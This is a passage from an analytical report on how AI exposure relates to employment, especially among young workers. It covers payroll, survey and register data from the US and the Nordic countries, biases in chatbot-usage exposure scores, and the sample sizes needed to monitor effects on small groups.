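| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | 5.7% | −11% | −0.6 |
| Aged 22–25, other occupations | 4.3% | +10% | +0.4 |
| Older workers | 90% | +6.9% | +6.2 |
| Everyone | 100% | +6% | +6.0 |

If the young workers in exposed jobs had kept pace, total employment would have grown by 7.2% instead of 6%. A difference of that size can have many causes, so the total alone gives no reason to suspect a problem among young workers. Even if every worker in the first row had lost their job, total employment would still have grown by about 1%.

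The total for young workers hides the fall in a different way, because employment fell in exposed jobs but grew in other jobs, and the two groups are similar in size. The decline in exposed jobs lowered the age band's employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other jobs raised it by about 4.

### What household surveys show

In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They used the same exposure scores but divided occupations into thirds and defined young workers as those aged 20 to 24. The share of these young workers in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Other groups held roughly steady or grew.

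The drop of 0.9 percentage points is about 5% of the original share. Even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by at most 0.1 percentage points, because people aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9% of the labour force.

This result supports the direction of the payroll finding but provides little evidence about its size. It measures a share of young people rather than a headcount, and its data end nine months earlier. The economists also averaged over 12 months to reduce noise, which makes recent changes slower to appear.

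Like the Stanford economists, Atkinson and Yamco found no sign that layoffs were responsible. Instead, fewer young people were moving directly from outside the labour force into exposed jobs. They also point out that unemployment figures by occupation can miss this decline, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who used to work in a café and can't find a programming job counts as an unemployed café worker, if at all. Unemployment among programmers could therefore stay low while it becomes harder for newcomers to get programming jobs.

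The Census Bureau's larger American Community Survey is harder to reconcile with the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two sources for workers aged 22 to 25 between 2022 and 2024. The table shows employment growth in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

| Sector | Payroll data | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23 | −21 |
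| Goods-producing | −4 | +6 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −11 | −5 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |
| Leisure and other services | −8 | −2 |
| All sectors | −13 | −2 |

Young workers in exposed office jobs fell far behind in both the survey and ADP's sample. In the survey, a large movement in the opposite direction in schools, hospitals and government nearly cancels this out, leaving an overall gap of −2 points that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. ADP's overall gap is larger partly because 34% of its young workers are in professional services, information and finance, compared with 22% in the survey.

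Some of the disagreement between the survey and the payroll data may come from a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights respondents. Without the weights, the gap in education, health and public administration shrinks from +25 to +11 points, and the overall gap widens from −2 to −4. The overall gap is still much smaller than in the payroll data, so the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to all young Americans.

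### Norway: a fall among developers, but not across exposed jobs

Norwegian employers report every employee to the government each month, so the data's coverage doesn't depend on which firms use a particular payroll company. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026) used these records to follow private-sector employment up to February 2026.

The first analysis covered four occupations. Among software developers aged 21 to 30, employment relative to the population of that age fell by about 18% after October 2022. Young customer service agents also did worse than their older colleagues, but by a smaller margin. The number of young electricians held roughly steady, and the number of young home health aides grew substantially. A report limited to these four occupations would have closely matched the American findings.

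The economists then ranked all occupations by exposure and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. For workers aged 21 to 30, they found no decline. Relative to the least exposed fifth, employment in the most exposed fifth averaged about 2% higher than before ChatGPT, with a margin of error from about −2% to +7%.

Both results can be true because developers are only one part of the most exposed fifth, which also includes office clerks, sales representatives and many others. Suppose developers made up a tenth of the young workers in that fifth. An 18% fall in their employment would lower young employment in the whole fifth by 1.8%, and 2% growth in the other jobs would offset that. The Norwegian data therefore support the claim that employment fell among young developers, but not that it fell among young people in exposed jobs generally.

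The result also changed when Hernæs and Kostøl followed the American design more closely, using ages 22 to 25 and only firms with at least ten workers in each age band. The most and least exposed fifths moved together until early 2025, when the most exposed fifth began to fall behind. By February 2026 the gap was about 30%. The economists treat this as an emerging pattern because the estimate depends on the final ten months of data from a much smaller sample. Since they changed both the age band and the set of firms, we can't tell which change made the difference.

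The average gap over the whole period since October 2022 is only about 3% and is not distinguishable from zero. Combining months is also aggregation, and averaging a late decline with two years of little change hides most of the decline.

### Sweden: a gap that grew with time

The same thing happened in Sweden. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly records of all employees to compare the most exposed quarter of occupations with less exposed ones at the same employer. For workers aged 22 to 25, the decline in employment after ChatGPT averaged only 1%, but it reached 5.5% by the first half of 2025. By then, employment had fallen by 4.9% among workers aged 26 to 30 and risen by 1.3% among those over 50.

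The average decline was about twice as large for young women (1.6%) as for young men (0.7%). Giving women the same mix of occupations as men narrows this difference by a third. The other two-thirds is a difference between young women and men in the same occupation, which occupation-level scores can't measure.

Exposed and less exposed jobs were already following somewhat different trends before ChatGPT in Sweden, Norway and the United States. But in Sweden, young workers in exposed jobs had been gaining slightly, so extending the earlier trend would not produce a decline.

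Results differ between neighbouring countries with similar labour laws. Hernæs and Kostøl cite a Finnish study that used the American design and found no effect on young workers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found an early-career decline like the American one, but their comparison of workplaces suggests that adopting chatbots did not cause it.

### Differences inside the exposure fifths

Young workers did badly on average in the fifth of American occupations most exposed to AI, but their numbers still rose in about 30% of those occupations, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth. The fifth an occupation belongs to is therefore a poor guide to what happened to its young workers.

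*Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, uses online career profiles to study these differences at large employers in the United States and the European Union. It groups workers by seniority instead of age and uses its own exposure score, built from news coverage of AI and work. The results for the exposure fifths look almost the same on both continents. By October 2025, junior employment in the most exposed fifth had fallen by about 5% in the United States and 4% in the EU relative to the least exposed fifth, after accounting for changes affecting the whole firm.

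The similarity between the EU and the United States partly disappears within single occupations. Among customer service representatives, employment in the two lowest seniority levels fell in both. Employment one level up grew in the EU but showed no clear change in the United States. An average that also includes accountants and programmers would mostly hide this difference.

In the same study, the correlation between exposure and changes in each occupation's share of employment for entry-level workers in the EU is −0.22 if larger occupations count for more, and much weaker if all occupations count equally. The pattern therefore comes mainly from a few large occupations. Even at −0.22, exposure accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

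Part of the remaining variation may come from how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude, but found no such decline where people mainly work on tasks with it. Two occupations can have the same exposure score but differ in how people use AI.

### Interest rates, remote work and other explanations

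The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Remote work had spread during the pandemic, and many jobs that can be done at home are also exposed to AI. Either change could have reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested such explanations by comparing occupations similar in the relevant respect. The estimates below are for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms continuously in the data from 2018.

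| What the comparison accounts for | Growth in the most exposed fifth minus the least exposed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. The jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. However, the economists acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It may miss how higher rates affected software companies.

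Sweden's central bank raised interest rates seven months before ChatGPT appeared, so the timing of changes there can help separate the effects of the two. Lodefalk and colleagues found that, across 4.6 million job adverts, those for occupations exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise. The further drop after ChatGPT was about 6% and could be due to chance. Interest rates therefore look like the better explanation for the fall in adverts, although the timing points more toward ChatGPT when exposure is measured with Eloundou and colleagues' scores. The fall in young workers' employment came later. Adverts also don't show who is hired, so an employer could post as many as before but hire older people.

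Studies disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), found that the link largely disappears after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with the payroll data and got the opposite result. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by 1.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure, and by 1.5 points after accounting for remote work.

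The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role, while the payroll study used the worker's age. A 40-year-old who changes careers is junior by the first definition only. Nobody has yet shown which difference matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues support their view by noting that the gap also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

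The decline could also have occurred because young people in exposed jobs happened to work for firms that were cutting back. To remove this effect, Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped jobs into fifths by AI exposure and compared the groups within the same firm in the same month. In this comparison, employment of young workers fell by about 7% in the most exposed fifth and 11% in the next, relative to the least exposed.

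These estimates have become less secure. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13% and then 16%, were firm-adjusted, but the 19% is not, so the three numbers don't form a trend. On the unadjusted measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. With the original rules for selecting firms, the adjusted decline in the most exposed fifth is now only about 5% and could be due to chance, although the decline in the next fifth is still about 12%. Comparisons within firms can also miss real effects of AI. For example, Hernæs and Kostøl note that these comparisons may leave out jobs lost because a firm closed or lost business to rivals using AI.

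Adjusting for **education**, measured as the share of graduates in each occupation, weakens the result most, cutting the gap by half. With all three factors included, the gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The smaller figure is better if the pandemic harmed the training of recent graduates, which would make education a confounder, but the larger one is better if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, because education is then a mediator. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as a range. The range is hard to narrow with these data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

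During the pandemic in 2020, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI gained about 13 percentage points relative to less exposed jobs. It has since lost about 30. About 13 of those points reverse the pandemic gain, and the other 17 need a different explanation.

### Which conclusions depend on the grouping?

There were no mass job losses, however the data are grouped. Total employment grew in the American payroll sample, and in Norway the most and least exposed fifths ended up within 0.2 percentage points of each other when all ages were combined. But as the arithmetic above shows, neither result rules out a large fall in a small group.

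The direction of the American finding is also fairly stable. With five other exposure indices, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth still fell by 10% to 13%. It fell in all four regions of the country, with declines ranging from about 7% in the South to 21% in the West. Removing computer occupations hardly changes the estimate.

The size of the decline among young workers is much less certain. About 30% of the payroll records lack a job title, and the economists fill in many of the missing titles from the same worker's other records. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations is 12% below its 2022 level with the filled-in titles and 8% below without them.

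The choice of age band also affects the result. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 18 percentage points for Americans aged 22 to 25 but only about 5 for those aged 26 to 30, so a study of everyone under 31 would find a weaker effect. A narrow band can also exaggerate the role of AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a general hiring slowdown would particularly affect workers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

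Claims about "exposed jobs" as a whole depend most on the country and on which occupations are counted as exposed. Employment weakened among young software developers in both the United States and Norway. It also weakened among young workers across exposed jobs in the American payroll data and the Swedish records, but not in Finland or among Norwegians aged 21 to 30.

### The danger of searching for a striking group

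Splitting data into finer groups can reveal effects that totals hide, but with enough splits, an apparent effect will nearly always turn up by chance. For example, comparing four exposure fifths with the least exposed one in each of six age bands gives 24 comparisons. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 71% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of statistical significance, which gives a false positive in 1 of every 20 cases where there is no effect.

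Dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons guards against chance findings, and here lowers the threshold from 5% to about 0.2%. The basic American estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 meets it easily, since chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times. The estimate that accounts for education doesn't meet even the 5% threshold. Passing this test rules out only chance, not other explanations such as interest rates.

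Researchers can search through measures as well as groups. Bagnoli and colleagues tried three exposure scores on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. With the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, junior employment fell by about 4 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. With their own news-based score, the difference was over 10 points, and losses rose steadily with exposure across the fifths. They chose the news-based score for the main study partly for that reason. A score chosen partly because it tracks job losses will tend to track them again, especially if the main study's larger sample includes some of the same companies.

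The best protection against a chance finding is to name the group before new data arrive. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues singled out workers aged 22 to 25. The gap has widened since then, which is better evidence than the original discovery, although the new data come from the same set of firms. The researchers' Canaries Dashboard, described in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), will update the main results every month.

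Monthly updates also make it easy to read too much into small changes. Hernæs and Kostøl run a similar dashboard for Norway, whose headline number is employment growth in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed fifth. Between the January 2025 and February 2026 data, it fell from +1.7 to −0.2 percentage points. The standard error is about two points, so the apparent decline could be entirely noise.

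## Who goes missing when exposure is measured from AI usage logs?

Most of the studies of young workers rank occupations by what AI could do. Other researchers rank them by what people ask a chatbot to do, using the conversation logs of a company such as Anthropic or Microsoft. These logs are large and recent, but they cover only that company's users, who differ from the workforce.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, scored American occupations by their recorded use of Claude. The most exposed quarter of workers was 16 percentage points more female than the 30% of workers with no recorded exposure. But when Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of Claude users to their sessions, only 12% of the roughly 9,700 respondents were women. The respondents were regular users who chose to answer, so women's share of all users could be higher. Even so, the scores for jobs that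 women mostly hold may largely describe how men use Claude.

### From conversations to occupation scores

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of data releases on the use of Claude, starting with conversations from December 2024. Yin and Ogut explain that a program called Clio compares the text of each anonymised conversation with O\*NET's task descriptions and picks the task closest in meaning. An occupation's share of all conversations is the percentage matched to its tasks. Recent releases separate the consumer app from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

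Massenkoff and McCrory combine these counts with the capability ratings of Eloundou and colleagues into a composite score. A task counts only if AI could plausibly speed it up and the logs contain at least 100 work uses. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of the time workers spend on each. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Cooks, bartenders and dishwashers score zero.

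A task can be missing from AI usage logs for several reasons. Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no evidence of people using Claude for it. Mouchel and colleagues point out that lawyers may use specialised legal services, which Claude's logs don't cover.

The minimum of 100 uses can also exclude small occupations. Suppose workers in two occupations use Claude equally often for a task, and the logs contain one use for every 1,000 workers. An occupation with 500,000 workers would have 500 recorded uses, but one with 50,000 workers would have only 50 and score zero for that task.

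Using about 200,000 Copilot conversations from September 2024, Microsoft's researchers gave each occupation a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how applicable AI is to its work.

### Which occupations fill the logs?

Yin and Ogut measure how far a platform's users differ from the workforce with a ratio for each occupation $k$:

$$\psi_k=\frac{\text{share of the platform's conversations}}{\text{share of employment}}$$

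An occupation with a ratio above 1 generates more conversations than expected for its size. All the data in the table are from Claude in February 2026, except the last column, which comes from a 2024 survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming and covers any generative AI product.

| Occupational group | Share of employment | Share of consumer conversations | Share of API conversations | Ratio, consumer | Used AI at work in the past week |
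|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 | 46.3% |
| Education | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 2.3 | 34.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 | 19.5% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.6 | 46.8% |
| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 7.5% |
| Construction and extraction | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.05 | 28.0% |
| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 12.6% |

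In a survey, 28% of construction workers said they had used AI at work in the past week, about 60% of the rate among computing workers. Yet computing generates well over 100 times as many consumer Claude conversations per worker as construction. The survey had only 284 construction workers and was not a random sample, so the 28% is rough, but sampling error could hardly explain why the gap in conversations is so much larger than the gap in the survey.

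This may be partly because construction workers use AI less often or use other products. In the same survey, 73% of people who used AI at work used ChatGPT, and 12% used Claude. Construction workers' conversations may also count toward other occupations.

### Conversations assigned to the wrong job

Clio classifies what a conversation is about, which can differ from the user's job. If a builder asks Claude to polish a letter to a client, the closest O\*NET task may belong to an editor.

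In a 2026 study summarised by Yin and Ogut, Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher compared chat data with workers' own reports of AI use. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations went to the task "edit written materials or documents", but only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include it. The most common 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of use in the chat data and 19% in workers' reports. The correlation between the two sources was below 0.4.

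Managers are one group that usage logs can miss. They made up 23% of respondents in Anthropic's linked survey, but only 4% of Claude sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for tasks other than management.

The ratio measures which occupations' tasks appear in conversations, and only indirectly which workers use the platform. Managers seem scarce on the platform based on conversations, which give management a ratio of 0.6, but plentiful based on survey respondents' own job titles, which would give a ratio of about 3.3. Some of this difference could come from who answered the survey, or from managers having fewer sessions each.

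### Reweighting scores to match the workforce

Yin and Ogut treat a usage-based score $M_k$ as the true exposure $E_k$ multiplied by the ratio, plus two sources of error:

$$M_k=\psi_k E_k+\text{selection within the occupation}+\text{noise}$$

Dividing a score by $\psi_k$ reweights it to the workforce. The result equals the true exposure if the two errors are zero and the score rises in proportion to the ratio.

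In an invented economy, 20% of workers are programmers, with a true exposure of 0.6, and 80% are shop assistants, with a true exposure of 0.3. Programmers generate 80% of the conversations, so their ratio of conversation share to workforce share is 4, and the shop assistants' is 0.25.

| What the score measures | Programmers | Shop assistants | Programmers, reweighted | Shop assistants, reweighted |
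|---|---|---|---|---|
| True exposure times the ratio | 2.4 | 0.075 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Share of conversations | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| True exposure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.2 |

Reweighting works in the first row. In the second, it leaves only each occupation's share of employment, as Yin and Ogut acknowledge, so the result contains no information about AI. In the third, it distorts a score that was already correct.

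Massenkoff and McCrory's composite is closer to the third row than the first. Once a task has 100 uses, further conversations don't raise its score, although Yin and Ogut describe the composite as weighting tasks by conversation shares. Reweighting therefore divides the composite by a ratio that mostly wasn't a factor in it.

After reweighting, the most exposed occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all of which employ large numbers of people. Yin and Ogut report that customer service representatives rise 145 ranks and statistical assistants fall 340. According to a note on their chart, these changes are measured from a ranking by share of consumer conversations, not from Massenkoff and McCrory's published ranking, where customer service representatives were already second. Customer service may rank low by consumer conversations because much of its AI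 use goes through the API.

Reweighting also can't recover workers who are entirely missing. Cooks and bartenders have a composite score of zero, which stays zero when divided by any positive ratio.

To show why the weighting matters, Yin and Ogut imagine a $10 billion retraining fund. Allocating it by Claude conversations sends $3.87 billion to occupations where pay is above the median and more than 60% of workers are graduates. Allocating it by employment instead gives every worker the same sum, however exposed they are. This is a good argument against allocating money by conversation counts, but it doesn't test whether a reweighted exposure score would be better.

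### Selection within an occupation

People also use AI more for some parts of their job than for others. Researchers spend an estimated 27.6% of their working time analysing data, but data analysis makes up 33.7% of their Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the share is 48.1%. Yin and Ogut have no such comparison for the whole workforce, so they can't correct for this kind of selection.

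Users can also differ from their colleagues. Anthropic found that women handed whole tasks over to Claude in a share of their sessions 7.3 percentage points lower than men in similar occupations. The composite gives full credit for handing a task over and half credit for working on it with Claude, so a task's score would be only about 0.04 lower if women's sessions alone determined it, on a scale where tasks that count score between 0.5 and 1. The effect could be larger for tasks that mostly women do, because these may never reach 100 recorded uses.

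### The effect on employment estimates

Yin and Ogut then tested how much the choice of score matters. They used US census surveys from 2015 to 2024 to compare how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with higher and lower scores. The estimates below are changes in the employment rate, in percentage points, per standard deviation of exposure. An asterisk marks estimates that are significant at the 5% level.

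| Score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Claude share, December 2024 | −0.116\* | −0.017 |
| Consumer Claude share, February 2026 | −0.222\* | −0.162\* |
| API Claude share, February 2026 | −0.152\* | −0.061 |
| Composite | −0.139\* | −0.003 |
| Composite, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Copilot | −0.191\* | −0.161\* |
| Copilot, reweighted | −0.110\* | −0.036 |

Reweighting shrinks the composite estimate by 93% and the Copilot estimate by 42%. Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to Copilot's users being more like the workforce. But without the two main pandemic years, the composite estimate is already close to zero before reweighting, and the Copilot estimate shrinks by 78%.

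The scores also cover different occupations, so the samples range from 8.6 million to 12.3 million records. Some of the variation between platforms could therefore come from which workers are included. The comparison between the original and reweighted composite avoids this problem because both use the same number of records.

None of these numbers is a reliable estimate of AI's effect. Yin and Ogut write in one place that employment trends before 2022 were similar in high- and low-scoring occupations for all seven scores tested, and in another that six of ten scores fail this test. Their appendix tables show that six of the seven fail and only the reweighted composite passes. By those six scores, employment in high-scoring occupations was already on a different path before ChatGPT.

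Yin and Ogut's comparison of Claude's two channels is also less conclusive than it first appears. When they rebuild the composite from each channel separately, the consumer estimates are negative and the API estimates are positive, but no API estimate is distinguishable from zero. Without 2020 and 2021, all three consumer estimates turn positive and two of the three API estimates turn negative.

The choice of score also changes how exposure relates to forecast job growth. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects slower employment growth from 2024 to 2034 in occupations with higher composite scores. Growth is 0.70 percentage points slower for each standard deviation increase in the score, or 0.38 points after Yin and Ogut's reweighting. Higher exposure goes with growth that is 1.50 points slower when measured by Copilot's score, but 1.67 points faster when measured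 by workers' own reports of using AI.

### Do the bounds contain the true effect?

Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range. By this range, one standard deviation more exposure on the composite lowers employment by between 0.01 and 0.14 percentage points. They assume that selection within occupations biases the estimate in the same direction as selection between occupations.

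With that assumption, however, the true effect would be outside the range between the two estimates. Suppose the true effect is −0.05, selection between occupations adds −0.06, and selection within them adds −0.03. The original estimate would be −0.14. Reweighting removes the between-occupation bias and gives −0.08, which is still more negative than the true effect.

If selection within occupations instead added +0.03, the estimates would be −0.08 and −0.02, and the true effect would be between them. The two estimates are therefore sure to bracket the true effect only if the two biases run in opposite directions and the within-occupation bias is no larger than the other. If data analysis is one of the tasks AI helps with most, the data on researchers suggest that the biases may run in the same direction, because computing work and data analysis are both overrepresented in the logs.

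Yin and Ogut's statistical model implies something else again. It assumes that a platform's score is unrelated to other causes of employment change. Leaving aside control variables, the estimate for one standard deviation is then

$$\hat b=\rho\,b$$

where $b$ is the effect of one standard deviation of true exposure and $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and true exposure. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a poor score can only make the effect look smaller. The true effect would then be at least 0.14 points, not at most 0.14. The different trends before 2022 suggest that this assumption fails as well.

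The gap between the two estimates is still a useful warning that the result depends on how the score treats the platform's users, but it doesn't set upper or lower bounds on AI's effect.

### Disabled workers, young workers and women

Yin and Ogut repeat the employment comparison for 15 subgroups with five scores, which gives 75 estimates. They highlight three groups for which the sign depends on the platform: workers with disabilities, workers under 25 and women. The appendix gives these estimates, again with asterisks for the 5% test:

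| Group | Composite | Composite, reweighted | Consumer Claude | API Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with disabilities | +0.148 | −0.101 | −0.521\* | −0.174 | −0.119 |
| Under 35 | −0.148\* | +0.036 | −0.294\* | −0.194\* | −0.358\* |
| Women | +0.074 | +0.008 | −0.129\* | −0.028 | +0.054 |
| Men | −0.388\* | −0.035 | −0.307\* | −0.235\* | −0.454\* |

The paper's text doesn't match this table. The text describes the estimate for workers with disabilities as positive with consumer Claude and negative with the composite, but the table shows the reverse. It describes the estimate for women as positive only with API Claude, but the table shows a negative estimate there. The table has no row for workers under 25. The closest is workers under 35, whose estimates are negative with every score except the reweighted composite.

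The sign of the estimate varies across scores for women and workers with disabilities, but only the consumer Claude estimates are distinguishable from zero. A researcher using consumer logs might conclude that AI had reduced disabled people's employment, while one using any of the other scores would find no clear effect. Excluding 2020 and 2021 makes the composite estimate for women statistically significant, at +0.228.

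These estimates don't measure how women or disabled people use AI. The estimate for women, for example, only compares women in high-scoring occupations with women in low-scoring ones.

Yin and Ogut also conclude that Claude's logs underrepresent occupations with many disabled or Black workers. They estimate the demographics of the workforce in the logs by assuming that each occupation's conversations come from the same demographic mix as its workers. This applies the neighborhood model from election research to chatbot users. This method can identify occupations that generate few conversations, but not which workers in those occupations use Claude. Anthropic's survey suggests that the assumption could be far off for women.

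Claims about low-paid workers have a related weakness. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) count occupations as highly exposed if they score at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index. They report that real wage growth in these occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, and by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter. But in the index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use, only 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5. If Edlich and Slok's data are similar, their result for low earners depends on a few unusual occupations and provides little evidence about cleaners, cooks or drivers.

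### Newer logs and other platforms

Massenkoff and McCrory had considered some of these problems before Yin and Ogut's paper appeared in May 2026. They acknowledge that every step of their method involves judgement, such as how much use is enough and how much extra weight to give tasks that are handed over to the AI. The ranking of occupations hardly changed across many alternative choices, which is reassuring about the formula. But all the alternatives used Claude's logs, so they couldn't test whether the choice of platform affects the ranking.

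Yin and Ogut checked how many occupations in the composite's most exposed quarter stay in the top quarter under other usage measures. If the top quarters are equally large, the published overlap means that 44% stay under Copilot's score and 32% under shares of consumer Claude conversations. Chance alone would give 25%. Some of the disagreement comes from the formulas, because the composite measures how much of a job AI covers, while a conversation share also depends on how many people have the job.

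Rankings also change as a platform grows. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quartile of the consumer Claude ranking, even though the two rankings correlated at 0.85. Using the newer conversation shares nearly doubles the estimated fall in employment, from 0.116 to 0.222 points. When Yin and Ogut put the same two sets of logs into a version of the composite, the estimated fall instead shrinks from 0.113 to 0.083.

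Claude's use is becoming more varied. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of consumer traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. In its June 2026 release, Anthropic replaced week-long samples with continuous sampling, so some changes since earlier releases may come from the new method. Anthropic also says that its early users were highly technical, while its newest ones bring tasks from lower-paid work. If the scores of low-paid occupations rise in later releases, the cause could be new users rather than any improvement in AI's ability to do those jobs.

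## How detailed must monitoring of advanced AI be?

Chatbot logs show what people ask an AI to do, but not which workers are becoming worse off. Payroll records, household surveys and employers' reports provide other information about AI's effects on work. Nobody can split any of these sources by task, occupation, demographic group, place and month all at once, so a government that monitors these effects has to choose which breakdowns it needs based on how it will use the figures.

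| Use | Tasks | Occupations | Groups | Places | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Whether people hand tasks over to AI or work on them with it | Detailed codes, for a short list | Age within occupation | Whole country | Monthly |
| Targeting aid | Only where jobs with the same title differ a lot | Detailed codes | Savings, age, education | Commuting zones | Yearly |
| Testing for unequal treatment | Each worker's own | Detailed codes | Sex, ethnicity, age and qualifications of each person | Same employer | A year or more of records |
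| National totals | None | None, or major groups | None, or broad ones | Whole country | Monthly |

To give early warning, monitoring needs to be fast and to track a few well-chosen combinations of characteristics. The fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI became clear only when economists looked at age and exposure together. It appeared in all four regions of the country, so local figures would have added little at first.

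Aid needs local detail, because a clerk's chances of finding another job depend on where the clerk lives. A concentrated loss may not show up at all in a national figure. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October. It would allow unemployment benefits, which now last up to 26 weeks, to last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%. According to Dallas Fed economists, people aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the American labour force, and about 15.5% of the employed people in that age group work in the most exposed third of occupations. If all of these workers, who are at most 1.4% of the labour force, lost their jobs while unemployment stood at 4.5%, the rate would rise to about 5.9%, far below the trigger.

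A separate trigger for every small group would have the opposite fault, because sampling error would often set it off. Suppose a survey reaches 100 members of a group each month and the group's true unemployment rate is a steady 5%. Sampling error alone would push the measured rate above 8.5% in about one month in 16. If the survey drew a new sample each month, more than half of such groups would qualify for extra benefits at least once a year.

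### The arithmetic of small cells

Dividing about 750 occupations by six age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups gives about 45,000 cells (750 × 6 × 2 × 5), before any breakdown by place.

Now suppose a statistical office wants to notice when unemployment in a cell rises from 5% to 7%. It uses the usual 5% significance test and wants 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. With simple random samples, the number of people it needs in each period is

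$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two unemployment rates, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for the 5% test and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power. The required sample is 7.85 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 people, and detecting a smaller change requires a far larger sample.

| Rise in unemployment | People needed per group and period |
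|---|---|
| 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,200 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 5% to 15% | 140 |

Putting 2,200 people in each of the 45,000 cells would take about 99 million people every period. The American labour force is only about 170 million, an average of 3,800 per cell, and most cells would be much smaller than that because workers are concentrated in a few large occupations.

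The main American household survey, the Current Population Survey (CPS), covers roughly 60,000 households a month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*. With about 1.3 labour force members per household, the survey would reach about 78,000 of these workers and jobseekers a month if every household answered. The next table compares this with other sources, using figures from Hernæs and Kostøl for Norway, Denmark and the ADP payroll sample.

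| Source | People per period | Average per cell | Groups of 2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Skills and Employment Surveys, latest wave | 5,784 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Danish surveys of chatbot use | about 25,000 | 0.6 | 11 |
| CPS, one month | up to 78,000 | 1.7 | 35 |
| US census surveys used by Yin and Ogut, one year | about 1.3 million | 29 | 590 |
| Norwegian employer register, one month | 3.1 million records | 69 | 1,400 |
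| ADP payroll sample, one month | 3.5 to 5 million | 78 to 111 | 1,600 to 2,300 |

The last column is only a guide to size, because payrolls and employer registers record jobs, not unemployment. A register that covers every employee also has no sampling error, although one employer's closure can still sharply change the figures for a cell of 69 people.

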